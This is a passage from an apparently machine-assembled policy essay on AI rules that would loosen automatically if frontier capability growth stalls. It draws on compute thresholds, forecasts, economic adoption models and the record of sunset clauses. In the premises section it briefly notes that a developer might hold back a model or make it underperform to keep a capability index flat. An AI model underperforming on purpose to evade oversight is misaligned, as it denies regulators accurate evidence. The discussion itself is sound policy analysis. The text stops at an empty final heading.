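# AI rules that loosen when capability growth stalls

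## Why AI rules might depend on how fast capabilities grow

A downward trigger is a provision that loosens a rule when a stated condition comes true. For artificial intelligence, the condition would be a stall in capability growth, meaning that the best models stop getting noticeably better. Speed is part of the case for regulating AI. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the state's law on advanced AI, the California legislature describes the frontier of the field as "rapidly evolving" and gives this as a reason to legislate. If a rule is based partly on the speed of progress, a stall removes part of the reason for it, and lawmakers could decide in advance what should then happen to the rule.

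### Models, compute and tests

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large collection of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights step by step as it processes a huge amount of text, images or other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or 21 trillion trillion operations. Developers often don't publish this figure, so Epoch estimates it from the size of the model and its dataset, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If that information is also missing, Epoch estimates compute from test scores, with an average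 error of about a factor of 2.2. Lawmakers care about compute because models trained with more of it tend to do better on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), as Epoch AI noted in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

A capability evaluation measures a model's ability directly by giving it tasks and scoring what it does. One test of hacking skill is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anterola, Ball and colleagues consider it the best public stand-in for the kind of autonomous attack that worries AI companies (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). Scores depend partly on the tools and computing time that testers allow, so they are usually a lower bound on what the model can do.

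Lawmakers use all of these facts to decide which models a rule covers. The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model falls under a rule, at 10^25 FLOP. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The FLOP figure is only a stand-in for capability, since the legal test in the European Commission's *Article 51* is whether the model has "high impact capabilities". California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the state reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says a Michigan bill would cover developers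 that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and over $100 million across their models in the previous twelve months.

The US executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on tested capability. Agencies must build classified benchmarks for cyber skill, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers can then give the government access to those models up to 30 days before release. This scheme is voluntary, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

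Some rules use compute or revenue as a proxy for ability, even though ability is the real concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes the popularity of these proxies to their being easier to administer and more predictable for companies, though imperfect. A developer knows its revenue and planned compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. However, a proxy can miss dangerous models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out just as dangerous.

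### A fixed line and a moving frontier

A number in a statute also stays put while the technology moves. EU negotiators settled on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and at the end of 2022 no known model had reached it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared the counts since then with a forecast of their own:

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (cumulative) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
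| 2022 | 0 | count |
| 2023 | 4 | count |
| 2024 | 24 | count |
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | forecast |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | forecast |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | forecast |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | forecast |

The forecasts are medians with 90% intervals. Kumar and Manning projected the world's total AI compute (growing about 4.1-fold a year), assumed that 30 to 40% of it goes to training released models, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. When they applied the same method to 2020 to 2023, the intervals contained every actual count. The forecasts are still rough because the underlying database leaves out obscure models, which lowers the count, and includes some models offered only outside Europe, so fewer of them fall under the Act. Past counts are uncertain too. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models at or above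 the line and another 22 that might be.

The direction is much less uncertain than the exact count. Epoch AI projects that the compute used in the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year, or tenfold in about 18 months. A model at the frontier when a legislature sets its threshold would have a tenth of the frontier's compute 18 months later. By February 2025, xAI had released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates was trained with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, 46 times the EU threshold. The hardware supply was still expanding in late 2026, with new global AI computing capacity doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

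Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that should change over time, and the Commission has the legal power to change it. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to an update, even though experts and EU governments had urged one. The rules became enforceable on August 2 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

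So the rule covers more models every year without anyone deciding that it should, but it doesn't narrow automatically when progress slows. If frontier capabilities stopped improving, every model above the threshold would stay above it, and developers further behind would keep crossing it as computing got cheaper. Companies might also keep spending more on training compute and gain little capability. The rule would loosen only if someone decided to loosen it or had already written a provision to do so.

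### Too late or too long

Lawmakers have reason to fear moving too slowly. When capabilities improve fast, the people who defend computer networks or guard against biological weapons have less time to adapt to each new model. Anterola and colleagues make this point about the prospect of AI speeding up its own development. The US government faced a version of this problem in April 2026. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and an administration that had opposed AI regulation for over a year began to consider reviewing models before release. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the industry must slow down (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

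Some companies' safety policies include thresholds for the speed of AI progress. Anthropic's is a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. OpenAI's is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". These are upward triggers, provisions that tighten a rule when a stated condition is met.

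Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the three into one measurable test. They use a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmark results. If a company's newest frontier model scores C₂ at time t₂ and an earlier one scored C₁ at time t₁, the rate of progress is

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The company crosses the threshold when r is at least five times a fixed historical rate, r₀, over a window of at least three months. For Mythos, the score rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the historical rate of 16.4 points a year, well below the required five. In a stall, this ratio would fall towards zero.

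Others fear that strict rules will outlast the reasons for them. Kumar and Manning warn that a growing list of covered models could overstretch regulators and impose duties on more and more developers, including those whose models have become unremarkable. Thresholds are already a political issue. France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In California, SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers was raised from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill.

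Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, expects that during a plateau policymakers would relax, industry would push to cut guardrails, and people who had warned of rapid progress would seem to have raised a false alarm. Meanwhile, chips would keep getting cheaper and more businesses would come to depend on AI. Progress could therefore resume abruptly, in a society with more at stake. Leicht thinks a plateau would probably be temporary. If so, loosening the rules would look most reasonable shortly before they mattered most.

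### The downward trigger and its neighbours

A downward trigger is one possible answer to both fears. Its drafters decide in advance what counts as a stall, who measures it, and which duties then get lighter. For example, a hypothetical law might require outside testing before every release of a frontier model, but cut this to one test a year if a named capability index has barely moved for two years. A drafter who shares Leicht's worry would add a re-tightening clause that restores the full duty if the index starts climbing again.

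Several more familiar ways of softening a rule can look similar to loosening it because capability growth has stalled. Repeal, for example, is a new political decision that needs no evidence about the technology. The Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on its first day in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Capabilities were growing quickly at the time.

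With a downward trigger, lawmakers decide in advance that a rule will loosen if specified conditions are met. An ordinary review only requires officials to reexamine the rule, and it could end with a stricter rule, a looser one or no change. For example, under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must assess every year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether the definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. Lawmakers removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. For the EU, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose regular reviews of the compute threshold.

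In 2026 the EU delayed its duties for "high-risk" AI systems, though the duty to tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot still took effect in August (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). A delayed duty applies in full on its new start date, whether or not capabilities have grown.

### The argument in five premises

The case for putting downward triggers into AI rules runs as follows.

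1. Growth itself justifies some AI rules.
2. Regulators can recognise a stall in growth.
3. Nobody can fake a stall cheaply.
4. People can rely on the law to loosen when the condition holds.
5. People can rely on the law to tighten again if growth resumes.

Therefore, lawmakers should write downward triggers into the rules that growth justifies.

The first premise distinguishes how capable models are from how fast they are improving. A stall stops the improvement but doesn't make models less capable, so the argument applies only to rules based at least partly on the speed of improvement. The second premise is that a regulator has to be able to tell a real plateau from a slow year or a test that has become too easy to show any improvement.

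Premise 3 is included because a trigger changes incentives. If a flat index brings lighter duties, a developer might hold back a model or let one underperform to keep the index flat. Anterola and colleagues note a similar problem with their own upward trigger, since a company could stay under the threshold by delaying a release.

The fourth premise accounts for most of the political appeal. A company or a sceptical legislator might accept a strict rule now in exchange for a promise that it will ease if the danger stops growing, but that promise gives them little assurance if a later government can ignore it. The fifth premise similarly reassures people who fear the next surge in capabilities and would otherwise have good reason to oppose any loosening.

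The conclusion needs all five premises. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). They probably aren't independent, though. For example, if developers can fake a stall, regulators will find it harder to recognise a real one, and a legislature will be slower to bind itself to the result.

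## Which rules a stall would give reason to loosen

The argument's first premise is that capability growth itself justifies some AI rules. One way to test this is to list the reasons for such rules and see which would still hold if models stopped improving.

### Four reasons for a rule

Most rules on frontier models rest on some mix of four reasons. The first is what models can already do. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen, that is a reason for safeguards whatever happens next. The second is fast progress, which leaves defenders less time to adapt. The third is uncertainty about the next model. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, points out that even a model's creators may not know at first what it can do. The fourth is that capability spreads, so something only one company's model could do last year may be possible on a home computer this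 year.

A stall gives a reason to loosen a rule only to the extent that the rule rests on the speed of capability growth or on uncertainty about what models can do. It removes the speed reason almost by definition. It weakens the uncertainty reason more slowly, because one flat year could be a pause and people may still discover unnoticed abilities in existing models. After several new models that are no better than the old ones, the next is less likely to bring a surprise. A stall doesn't reduce the capability that models already have, and that capability keeps spreading.

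### If the frontier froze today

Leaving aside the problem of measurement, suppose that from December 2026 no developer could build a model more capable than the best existing one, and that everyone knew this. Companies would still release new models, but these would be cheaper or faster versions of existing models, or rivals' attempts to match them. What should happen to the duties that AI laws commonly impose?

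In a stall, it would probably be better to raise the size of training run that developers must report in advance than to abolish the duty. Governments want to hear about an unusually large run because the resulting model might be unusually capable, and in a stall it wouldn't be. But dropping the duty would spare companies very little work. Winter and Bullock estimate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have had about five companies each send the Commerce Department one email every few months. The companies didn't object to the basic idea. Notices would also be an early sign that someone was trying to restart growth, which officials would need to know to operate a re-tightening clause.

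Relaxing pre-release testing would save more. Current tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens rely heavily on manual work by experts. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) says that a large firm can afford this but a small one may not. The main reason to repeat such tests for every release is uncertainty about what the new model can do. In a stall, a developer's tenth model at the same level would probably have much the same abilities as its ninth. Regulators could then test only a sample of releases, plus any that come with new tools or altered safeguards, though they should first wait for a run of uneventful results. A developer reaching the frontier for the first time should still face the full test, since nobody would have checked its safeguards yet.

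Safeguards against help with biological weapons depend almost entirely on how capable a model is. O'Keefe and Frazier sketch a law that would cover a model if it raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halved the cost, compared with having only the internet. A model that meets this condition is just as helpful to a terrorist if its successor is no better. Better defences, such as faster vaccine production, could justify loosening these safeguards, but a flat capability index isn't evidence that defences have improved.

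A stall might at first justify stricter rules for securing model weights. While capabilities are advancing, stolen weights lose much of their value as better models replace them. In a stall, they would stay state of the art. Later, open-weight models, which anyone can download, could catch up and leave thieves with little worth stealing. That would be unwelcome, but it might make the security rules less useful. A trigger for loosening them should therefore depend on how close open models are to the frontier.

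A stall wouldn't weaken the case for requiring companies to report incidents. Incidents come from people using AI, and use could keep growing during a stall. The reports might even become more valuable, because lessons from this year's models would still apply to next year's. Officials could let companies submit reports in batches for types of failure that they already understand.

The first premise is therefore true of only part of a typical AI law. Capability growth helps justify rules on how often developers test their models and how much they tell governments in advance, but it is a much weaker reason for duties that protect people from what models can already do.

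### How danger can rise at a fixed frontier

Even if the best models stopped improving, the total danger they pose could grow as more people gained access to them at lower cost and with better tools.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token (a short piece of text) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If prices kept falling at five- to tenfold a year, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years. Part of the decline comes from better algorithms, and those gains might stop if progress at the frontier stops. But cheaper hardware and competition between companies also contribute, and they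 could continue.

A cost of $1,000 is realistic for some attacks. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't reached users yet, leaving them open to attack. On hacking skills, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier.

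Estimates of the overall gap between open and closed models vary:

- Epoch AI puts the average lag at about four months since January 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate.
- For cyber skills, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
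- In *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, participants placed DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model, five months behind one group of closed models and eight to nine months behind another.

The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep unlocking more valuable tasks. In a stall, the closed models would stop improving, and open developers would reach the frontier within months if they kept up their pace, although whatever had stopped the leaders might slow them down too. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, open models matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after its release, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a combined measure. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card also matched frontier performance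 within a year.

A model can also do more with tools that let it search the web, run code and check its own work than it can in a plain chat window. If testers kept the tools the same from year to year, a capability index could stay flat while attackers used better tools to get more out of existing models.

AISI treats the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Once a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the risk of misuse persists and can't be reversed. Current oversight may miss this risk, because the US government's voluntary framework doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

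During a stall, the danger might stop rising, because defenders would face a threat that was no longer changing and could use the same models to find and fix weaknesses. After a few years they might be ahead of attackers, and rules justified by the spread of AI capabilities could then loosen too. But regulators would need to see actual harm falling, or defences holding up in tests, before concluding that defenders were ahead.

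### The economics of learning before adopting

Economists have studied the related question of how quickly a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems, so waiting provides information.

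When the possible damage is large, a sector should switch only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

The left side is what the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at rate λ, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with the new technology. The bracket is the total loss from being stuck over all later years, including the damage δ. The discount rate is ρ, and g_N and g_O are the two growth rates.

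When the new technology grows faster, ρ − g_N is smaller and the expected loss is larger, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage. In their example, with a 4% discount rate and a 20% initial chance of disaster, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, but almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

A stall is like a sudden fall in g_N while everything else stays the same. With the example's numbers, cutting growth from 3.8% to 2.6% raises ρ − g_N from 0.2% to 1.4%. The share of sectors that should be using the technology at that moment then rises sevenfold, up to a maximum of 100%. This supports the first premise, that slower growth can be a reason to loosen even when the technology is as powerful as before.

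Acemoglu and Lensman also derive a tax that would make companies take account of the damage they might do to others. It changes each year at the rate

g_N − λ(1 − μ)

Growth raises the tax, and each year without a disaster lowers it. At the start of the example, learning lowers the tax by 4% a year, so growth of 3.8% almost cancels the decline. If growth stopped, the tax would fall by the full 4%. It would still fall gradually, as evidence of safety accumulated, rather than drop to zero as soon as someone declared a plateau.

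This model's result reverses if the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits, in which case faster growth favours faster adoption. The model is also about using a technology, while most frontier AI rules are about building and releasing it. And the growth rates in the example are for economic output, so they can't be used to set a benchmark threshold.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where harms come to light only through real use. His model has two periods. Each unit of use brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, damage d, which is larger than b. If everyone adopts in the first period, society learns for certain whether the damage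 is real. If it can also reverse the decision, the expected value of adopting at once is

b − μd + w(1 − μ)b

where w is the weight on the second period. For example, let b be 1, d be 3, w be 0.9 and μ be 45%. The first period brings an expected loss of 0.35. The second brings an expected gain of 0.495, because society carries on only if the technology has proved harmless. Immediate adoption is worthwhile overall, although it wouldn't be if society learned nothing from it.

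The answer changes if adoption can't be reversed. Gans calls a planner optimistic if they would adopt without any further information, and compares first-period adoption with a world where nobody can learn:

| How society learns | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for optimists, often faster for pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

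This suggests that AI rules should take into account whether developers can undo a release. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, at least until too many customers depend on it, but it can't recall published weights. During a stall, regulators could loosen the conditions for hosted models first and watch what happens, while keeping stricter conditions for open release. Gans's argument is also a reason to keep incident reporting, since learning through use requires someone to record what goes wrong.

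### Starting strict or starting light

A downward trigger fits a system that starts strict and loosens later. The alternative is to start with light rules and tighten them when there is evidence of danger. Winter and Bullock make the strongest case for starting light. They argue that governments are bad at predicting technology and that rules are hard to change. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost immediately. California's vetoed 2024 AI bill would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

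Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing governments to regulate well. They want reporting duties, whistleblower protections, government testing, better security for model weights and many more expert staff. They also favour upward triggers, which are rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs.

Rules are hard to change, which is a problem for both approaches. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A legislature that is too slow to repeal a bad rule may also be too slow to pass an urgent one. They propose giving agencies flexible powers in advance, but lawmakers can also write in advance a trigger that loosens a rule. If such triggers worked reliably, there would be less reason to fear strict rules outlasting their purpose, and the choice would depend more on which mistakes people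 can reverse. Too much caution delays products and may entrench large companies, while too little could put a dangerous model permanently in public hands. That favours starting with strict rules for open release of the most dangerous models and lighter rules for uses that a company can stop.

Winter and Bullock concede that most of their measures would be redundant if progress levelled off and transformative AI was clearly not on the horizon. By transformative AI they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This concession seems too broad. One of their examples of danger is Anthropic's bug-finding Mythos model, and protecting the weights of a model like that would make sense even if nobody ever built a better one.

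O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose that some rules take effect only once AI can cheaply do the work of complying with them, such as running safety tests and writing reports for regulators. They call this an automatability trigger, and they expect AI to take over much of that work. Before their sample law on models that help make pathogens took effect, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that a suitable automated test exists. With their illustrative figures, the test could wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones. It would have to be available to every covered firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model.

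The advantage is that small companies could afford to comply from the first day. But as O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools for compliance do. If a stall began before the automated test was accurate enough, the law might never take effect, even as the models that prompted it became cheaper and more widespread. Falling prices would help meet the $10,000 limit but wouldn't necessarily reduce the test's error rates.

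Cheap compliance would also weaken the case for downward triggers, because companies would save little by skipping a test that costs almost nothing. But some duties would stay expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier's examples include testing that needs human judgment and a possible six-month wait before a developer may release the weights of its most advanced models. Such a wait is meant to give society time to prepare for new capabilities, so it achieves little if the new model can do no more than models that have already been public for six months. A waiting period is therefore a better candidate for a downward trigger than a requirement to give advance notice, which costs little to keep.

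## Sunset clauses and what happens when they fall due

The simplest way to arrange in advance for a rule to loosen is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The idea dates back at least to the US Constitution, which limits military appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the need for an army at least that often. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) lists dozens of later examples, including Japanese laws to help the textile industry adjust, which remained in force as temporary measures for twenty years.

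### Who has to act

Suppose most of the House of Representatives supports a law and most of the Senate opposes it. A permanent law would survive because the Senate can't repeal it alone, but a law with a sunset clause would end on its expiry date because the House can't renew it alone. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the First Congress, warned that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block a repeal. With an end date, either can block a renewal, although two-thirds of both chambers can override a president's veto.

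Under a plain sunset clause, a law expires on a set date, with no other condition to meet. To keep it, supporters have to draft a renewal bill, find time for it, win a majority in both chambers and get the president's signature. Opponents only have to block one of those steps, and they can demand changes to the law in exchange for their votes.

Many US states pair sunset clauses with a required review. For a licensing board, for example, legislative staff or auditors interview its members, read its accounts and complaint records, and recommend renewal, changes, a merger or termination. Supporters still need the votes to renew the board, but officials have to justify its work first, and a favourable report makes renewal easier to defend.

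A conditional sunset depends on a finding as well as a date, so its drafters can choose which side has to produce the evidence. US anti-dumping duties, extra tariffs on imports sold at unfairly low prices, end after five years unless two federal agencies find that the dumping and the harm to American producers would probably continue or return. If no American producer responds to the notice of review, the duty ends. An AI law could do the opposite and keep a testing requirement for every release in force past the date unless an evaluator found that capabilities had stalled. People who wanted lighter rules would then need to produce the evidence, and a deadlocked legislature would leave the requirement in place.

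### Does waiting produce better decisions?

Gersen's main argument for temporary laws is that legislators know more later. If they are likely to get a new policy wrong, a second vote gives them a chance to correct it. Temporary laws also help when the public has just become frightened of something. People tend to overestimate new and vivid risks, and politicians often can't resist the pressure to act, but they can wait until the fear has faded before making a permanent commitment. Companies also often know more than legislators about their own business, and a lobbyist has more reason to tell the truth if he expects to be back in three years asking for something else.

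These benefits disappear if legislators debate a law carelessly because it is temporary. Gersen also accepts that if the first decision was right, a second vote mostly gives opponents another chance to end a good law.

Renewal takes effort too. Leaving aside the work of defending a law between votes, a temporary law takes less effort overall than a permanent one if

E_T + δ^k R < E_P

where E_T and E_P are the costs of passing the temporary and permanent versions, R is the cost of renewal after k years, and δ is a discount factor for each year of delay. For example, let the permanent law cost 100, the temporary one 70 and the renewal 70, with δ at 0.95. Counting a single renewal, the temporary law costs about 130 if its term is three years and about 95 if its term is twenty. Short terms are therefore expensive, which is awkward for AI, where the pace of change is the reason for wanting a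 short term. Gersen adds that opponents rarely bother to attack a law that is about to expire, which saves its supporters some work and makes the overall comparison ambiguous.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that legislators make much use of what they learn. They have to choose the length and scope of a sunset before they know when useful evidence will arrive, and when the sunset falls due, interest-group pressure often matters more than the evidence. Congress also enforces its own rules, so it can waive any that were meant to make it deliberate more carefully.

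Kysar's evidence comes mostly from tax law. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen minor federal tax provisions had expiry dates. A 2010 list of expiring provisions had 251. Congress used the dates to make tax cuts look cheaper in official estimates, then exempted many of the renewals from its own budget rules. Voters had come to feel entitled to the lower taxes, so letting the cuts expire would have felt like a tax increase.

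Kysar also thinks that temporary laws do harm. The constant threat of expiry lets legislators extract more from interest groups that want a renewal, and neither companies nor government agencies can plan properly. One example is a 2004 tax break that, for one year, let companies deduct 85% of the profits they brought home from foreign subsidiaries. Congress's tax staff estimated that it would raise $2.8 billion in the first year but lose $3.3 billion over the rest of the ten-year budget period. Part of the expected loss came from companies keeping later profits abroad while they waited for another tax holiday. An AI developer that expected a testing rule to lapse in six months might similarly hold back a release until then.

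Gersen's and Kysar's arguments are closer when applied to AI than the titles of their papers suggest. Gersen would prefer temporary laws for newly recognised risks. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and a first law on frontier models has elements of both. They would probably disagree more about later renewals, because the case for sunsets then depends on whether legislators respond to what they have learned.

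### The record in the states

Colorado passed the first modern state sunset law in 1976. By 2014 only three states had never had one, although five had repealed theirs. Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews of boards and laws in eleven states, nearly all of them between 2005 and 2014:

| State | Reviewed | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
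| Ohio | 274 | 79 | 29% |
| Texas | 79 | 14 | 18% |
| Maryland | 47 | 3 | 6% |
| Nevada | 29 | 3 | 10% |
| Oklahoma | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Washington and Hawaii | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware | 48 | 0 | 0% |
| All eleven | 505 | 104 | 21% |

Ohio reviews an unusually large number of small boards and ad hoc committees, and excluding it lowers the share that ended to about 11%. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi complained in 1982 that sunset laws abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

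A low abolition rate doesn't prove that reviews fail, since most of the boards may have deserved to survive. Reviews can also lead to changes short of abolition. In a small, unscientific sample of 15 reports that Baugus and Bose examined, seven led to renewal with significant changes or recommendations, and only two led to abolition. Even abolishing a board may not remove its rules. Maryland closed its board for electrologists, who remove hair with electric current, because there were too few of them to pay for it. A committee under the state's nursing board took over its work.

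The evidence on savings is mixed. A Nevada study estimated that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews over 27 years. But a comparison across states found that those with sunset laws spent only slightly less than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Guns and surveillance

The best-known federal law to lapse is the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons. It had a ten-year sunset clause, and Congress let it expire in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Congress also debated the expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law it had passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It extended them briefly in late 2005 and renewed most of them in March 2006.

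Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Earlier renewal cycles lasted more than five years, according to *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* (Marquis, 2025), but the 2024 law set a new deadline of April 20, 2026 (Brookings, 2026). The Senate missed a deadline in 2024, which caused a brief lapse, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the 2026 lapse the first meaningful one.

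The 2026 renewal went badly:

- In mid-April, votes on a five-year and an 18-month renewal both failed. Congress passed an extension to April 30, Michigan Public (2026) reported.
- On April 30, the House voted 261 to 111 for another extension, to June 12, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026).
- On June 11, the House rejected a further extension, and the law lapsed the next day.

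The main dispute was over whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, blamed the lapse on Republican leaders who wouldn't allow votes on reforms. An uproar over Bill Pulte, the president's pick for acting director of national intelligence, also hindered the extension, though it was unrelated to the law's merits. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that the uproar could doom the June vote.

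Surveillance continued after FISA Section 702 lapsed. The law's transition rules keep existing court approvals valid until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court had approved another year of collection in March 2026, so collection can continue until about March 17, 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not a "horrific risk", but that accepting any avoidable risk was irresponsible.

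In November, supporters hoped to attach a renewal of FISA Section 702 to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, quotes Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, predicting "a very different 702" if the vote was delayed until 2027. Congress still had not restored the law in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

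### Why some laws lapse

These outcomes depended on who would lose something on the expiry date and whether those people could assemble a majority, and not much on whether the original problem had gone away.

Renewed laws tend to have organised defenders who rely on them. State licensing boards have their staff and often the profession they license. Section 702 has the intelligence agencies, which told Congress that delay would put lives at risk and that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. The assault weapons ban, which lapsed, had organised opponents, while its benefits were spread across the public. The law on independent counsels, who investigated senior officials, also restricted powerful people. Congress renewed it several times after 1978 before letting it lapse.

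A law with strong defenders can still expire, as happened in 2026. The transition rules probably contributed to the lapse, because legislators could vote against an extension knowing that collection would continue for nine months.

These are a few prominent cases, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is discouraging for AI safety rules. A duty to test frontier models burdens a few rich companies and spreads the benefits across everyone else, much like the weapons ban. Intelligence agencies would defend a rule that gave them early access to new models. If both rules had sunset clauses, the testing duty would be more likely to lapse, regardless of how capabilities were changing.

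### Frazier's proposal for AI

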